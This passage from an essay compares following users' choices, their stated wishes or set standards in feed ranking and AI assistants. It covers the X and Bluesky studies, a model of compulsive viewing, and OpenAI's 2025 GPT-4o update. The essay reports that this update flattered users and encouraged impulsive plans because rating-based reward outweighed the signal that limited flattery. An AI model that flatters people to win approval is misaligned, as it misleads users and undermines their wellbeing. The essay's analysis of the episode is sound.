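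A newer study of X reached a similar conclusion about engagement. 404 Media's *X’s algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) reports that X's ranking put engagement above everything else and showed people who said they were Democrats more posts designed to provoke anger, for reasons that remain unclear. According to Stanford University (2026), the ranking counts reading time and reposts but gives particular weight to replies. The choice to reply is easy to misread, because people often reply to posts they wish they hadn't seen.

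The social psychologist William Brady and his colleagues tested a different remedy on the social network Bluesky. For two months around the 2024 American election, they compared three feeds (Northwestern University, 2026). One favoured posts that people were likely to engage with, and another showed the latest posts first. The third, a redesigned feed, was designed to show fewer posts from people who post constantly, fewer toxic posts and more constructive ones. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, the engagement feed showed people more toxic posts and made them think politics was more polarised. The redesigned feed showed less divisive content, and people enjoyed the platform more.

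The researchers decided what a good conversation would look like and redesigned the feed to produce one, rather than ranking posts by each user's clicks or stated wishes. Its success therefore supports the fourth position, that systems should follow a standard instead of preferences. But the researchers judged that success partly by asking people whether they enjoyed using the platform. They also didn't test a feed based on stated wishes, which might have done better or worse.

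### Why more use can bring less benefit

These studies raise the question of how people can spend more time on something they value less. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) answers it with a model of a platform that aims only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. In the model, each user has an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective side, which thinks ahead.

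Suppose Ana opens a video app on a tired Wednesday evening. While she is interested, each video is worth v to her, and after each one there is a probability q that she stays interested. Once she loses interest, further videos are worth nothing to her. But with probability p, a video is so gripping that she goes straight on to the next one without deciding to. She can leave only after a video that doesn't grip her. The time each video takes would be worth W if she spent it on something else, such as sleep. If she opens the app at all, then on average:

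videos watched = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − p × W ÷ (1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the videos she watches while she is interested, and the second covers those she watches afterwards. If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, she watches five videos with interest, each of which leaves her 1 unit better off. Every video after that leaves her 1 unit worse off.

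| Chance that a video grips her (p) | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, opening the app would lead her to watch 14 videos and lose 4 units, so she doesn't open it. As the platform makes its videos more gripping, her use rises steadily and then drops to zero, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that if a platform can change only how gripping its content is, the design that keeps people longest gives them no net benefit.

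The platform could also increase her use by making the videos more interesting. If none of them gripped her but q rose to 0.875, she would watch eight videos and gain 8 units. She also watches eight in the third row of the table, where she gains only 2. A platform that knows only how many videos she watched can't tell these cases apart.

Gripping videos can be good for her, because they may also be better videos. If each one is worth 2 + 0.8p while she is interested, her benefit rises from 5 to 6 units as p goes from 0 to 1/2, but falls back to 5 by p = 3/4. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a host who keeps refilling whichever bowl his guests empty, which is kind if the bowl contains salad but may not be if it contains potato chips.

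The model supports treating choices as fallible evidence of what a person's reflective side wants. Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that they take this side's preferences as the real ones, an assumption much like the one behind the phone-use study's estimate of self-control problems. Someone who counted the impulsive side's enjoyment as a benefit would rate long sessions more highly.

The model also suggests that some choices are better evidence than others. Ana's reflective side decides whether to open the app, so if she comes back tomorrow, that reveals more about what the app is worth to her than if she watches an eighth video tonight. Milli and colleagues describe a recommendation system that applies a similar idea by learning from when people return to a platform.

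### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Four days later, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong. During training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

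Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.8, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.7. If the ratings are weighted at 0.5, the frank answer wins by 1.25 to 1.15. If they are weighted at 1.5, the flattering answer wins by 1.85 to 1.75. Users like flattery only slightly more in both cases, but training favours whichever answer has the higher total, so with enough training the model might flatter people nearly all the time.

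We don't know how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the company had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory. OpenAI has seen cases where memory made flattery worse.

OpenAI had also tested the model before releasing it, and both the automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. OpenAI judges such trials by ratings, side-by-side comparisons and how people use the model, so the evidence included both words and choices. But some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and none of the tests for approving a release measured flattery. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

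If we judge by OpenAI's own view of how its models should behave, the episode supports relying on standards for a good assistant. The experts who noticed a problem knew those standards well, whereas the trial measured what users liked. Someone who trusts users could object that OpenAI should not have overruled people who enjoyed the new model, although user feedback after the release was among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw it. Users' opinions may therefore have depended on how long they had used the model or on how OpenAI collected those opinions.

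OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company still planned to learn from users, but said it would revise its methods to give heavy weight to their long-term satisfaction.

### What a thumbs-up leaves out

A thumbs-up is a statement rather than a choice if the test is whether the person has to live with the result. Ana already has her answer when she presses the button, and pressing it doesn't change that answer or require her to give anything up.

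A thumbs-up isn't a considered statement either. Suppose she tells a chatbot on Wednesday evening that she is thinking of giving up the gym. It could praise her for listening to her body, or ask whether she felt the same way on Sunday. If it praises her, she may well give the reply a thumbs-up because it is pleasant to read when she is tired. But nobody has asked her whether she wants a chatbot that agrees with her whenever she is tired, and she might say no. She also hasn't seen the other reply, explained her reasons or found out how the advice will work out.

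The chatbot's developer could ask Ana a week later whether the conversation had helped. Her answer would be closer to a considered statement, but fewer people would reply, and those who did might not be typical. A thumbs-down may already be more useful than a thumbs-up, since OpenAI says it usually means something went wrong. Ana can notice that the chatbot has given her the wrong opening hours without thinking about her long-term goals.

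Ratings also affect people who never gave any. If Ana gives a flattering answer a good rating on a bad evening, the rating doesn't benefit her immediately, but it can help train a model that other people will use. OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish guidance on how their models should treat users' wishes. In January 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was moving away from a simple list of rules for its model Claude. Under its replacement, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the model should consider what a user wants right now, the goals behind the request, any unstated preferences, the user's right to decide about their own life, and their long-term wellbeing.

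When these conflict, the model can raise concerns but should generally respect the user's decision. For example, if a programmer asks it to fix a bug in a way it considers poor, it can say so but should then try to fix the bug the programmer's way. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid encouraging people to depend on it, except in ways they "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, but that changes if she has said she wants to improve her skills.

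In the October 2025 version of its rules for models, the Model Spec, which has since been updated, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to obey users and developers except in specified categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. It gives human autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons. Describing an earlier revision, OpenAI said that models should try to understand users' goals and give critical feedback where appropriate, while helping users make their own decisions.

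Suppose Ana booked a class on Sunday and asks the assistant on Wednesday to cancel it. Under both Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules, the assistant could remind her why she booked it and should then cancel it. The rules differ more in how much they leave to the model's judgement. Anthropic wants the model to weigh Ana's long-term wellbeing, so the assistant might notice that she has cancelled every week for a month and ask whether the class suits her. It might also misjudge her and start to nag, though Anthropic warns against paternalism. OpenAI's approach makes the assistant more predictable, but relies more on Ana to ask for the help she needs.

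Both companies set standards for how an assistant should behave, as the fourth position recommends, and both rely mainly on users' words to find out what they want. OpenAI's rules give more weight to following legitimate instructions. Anthropic also wants people to feel better off after using Claude, which is harder to test because flattery might also make Ana feel better off, though perhaps only until the next morning.

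Writing rules for a model doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users even though its Model Spec already discouraged flattery, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Researchers could test how well the rules work by giving models requests that conflict with a user's stated goals, then asking the users some weeks later whether the model handled the requests well.

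The case becomes harder if Ana told the assistant on Sunday not to let her cancel. Both instructions come from her, so neither ranking whose instructions count nor respecting her autonomy settles which one to follow. She might agree in advance that the assistant will wait ten minutes before it cancels a class, which would give her time to reconsider on Wednesday and still leave the decision to her.
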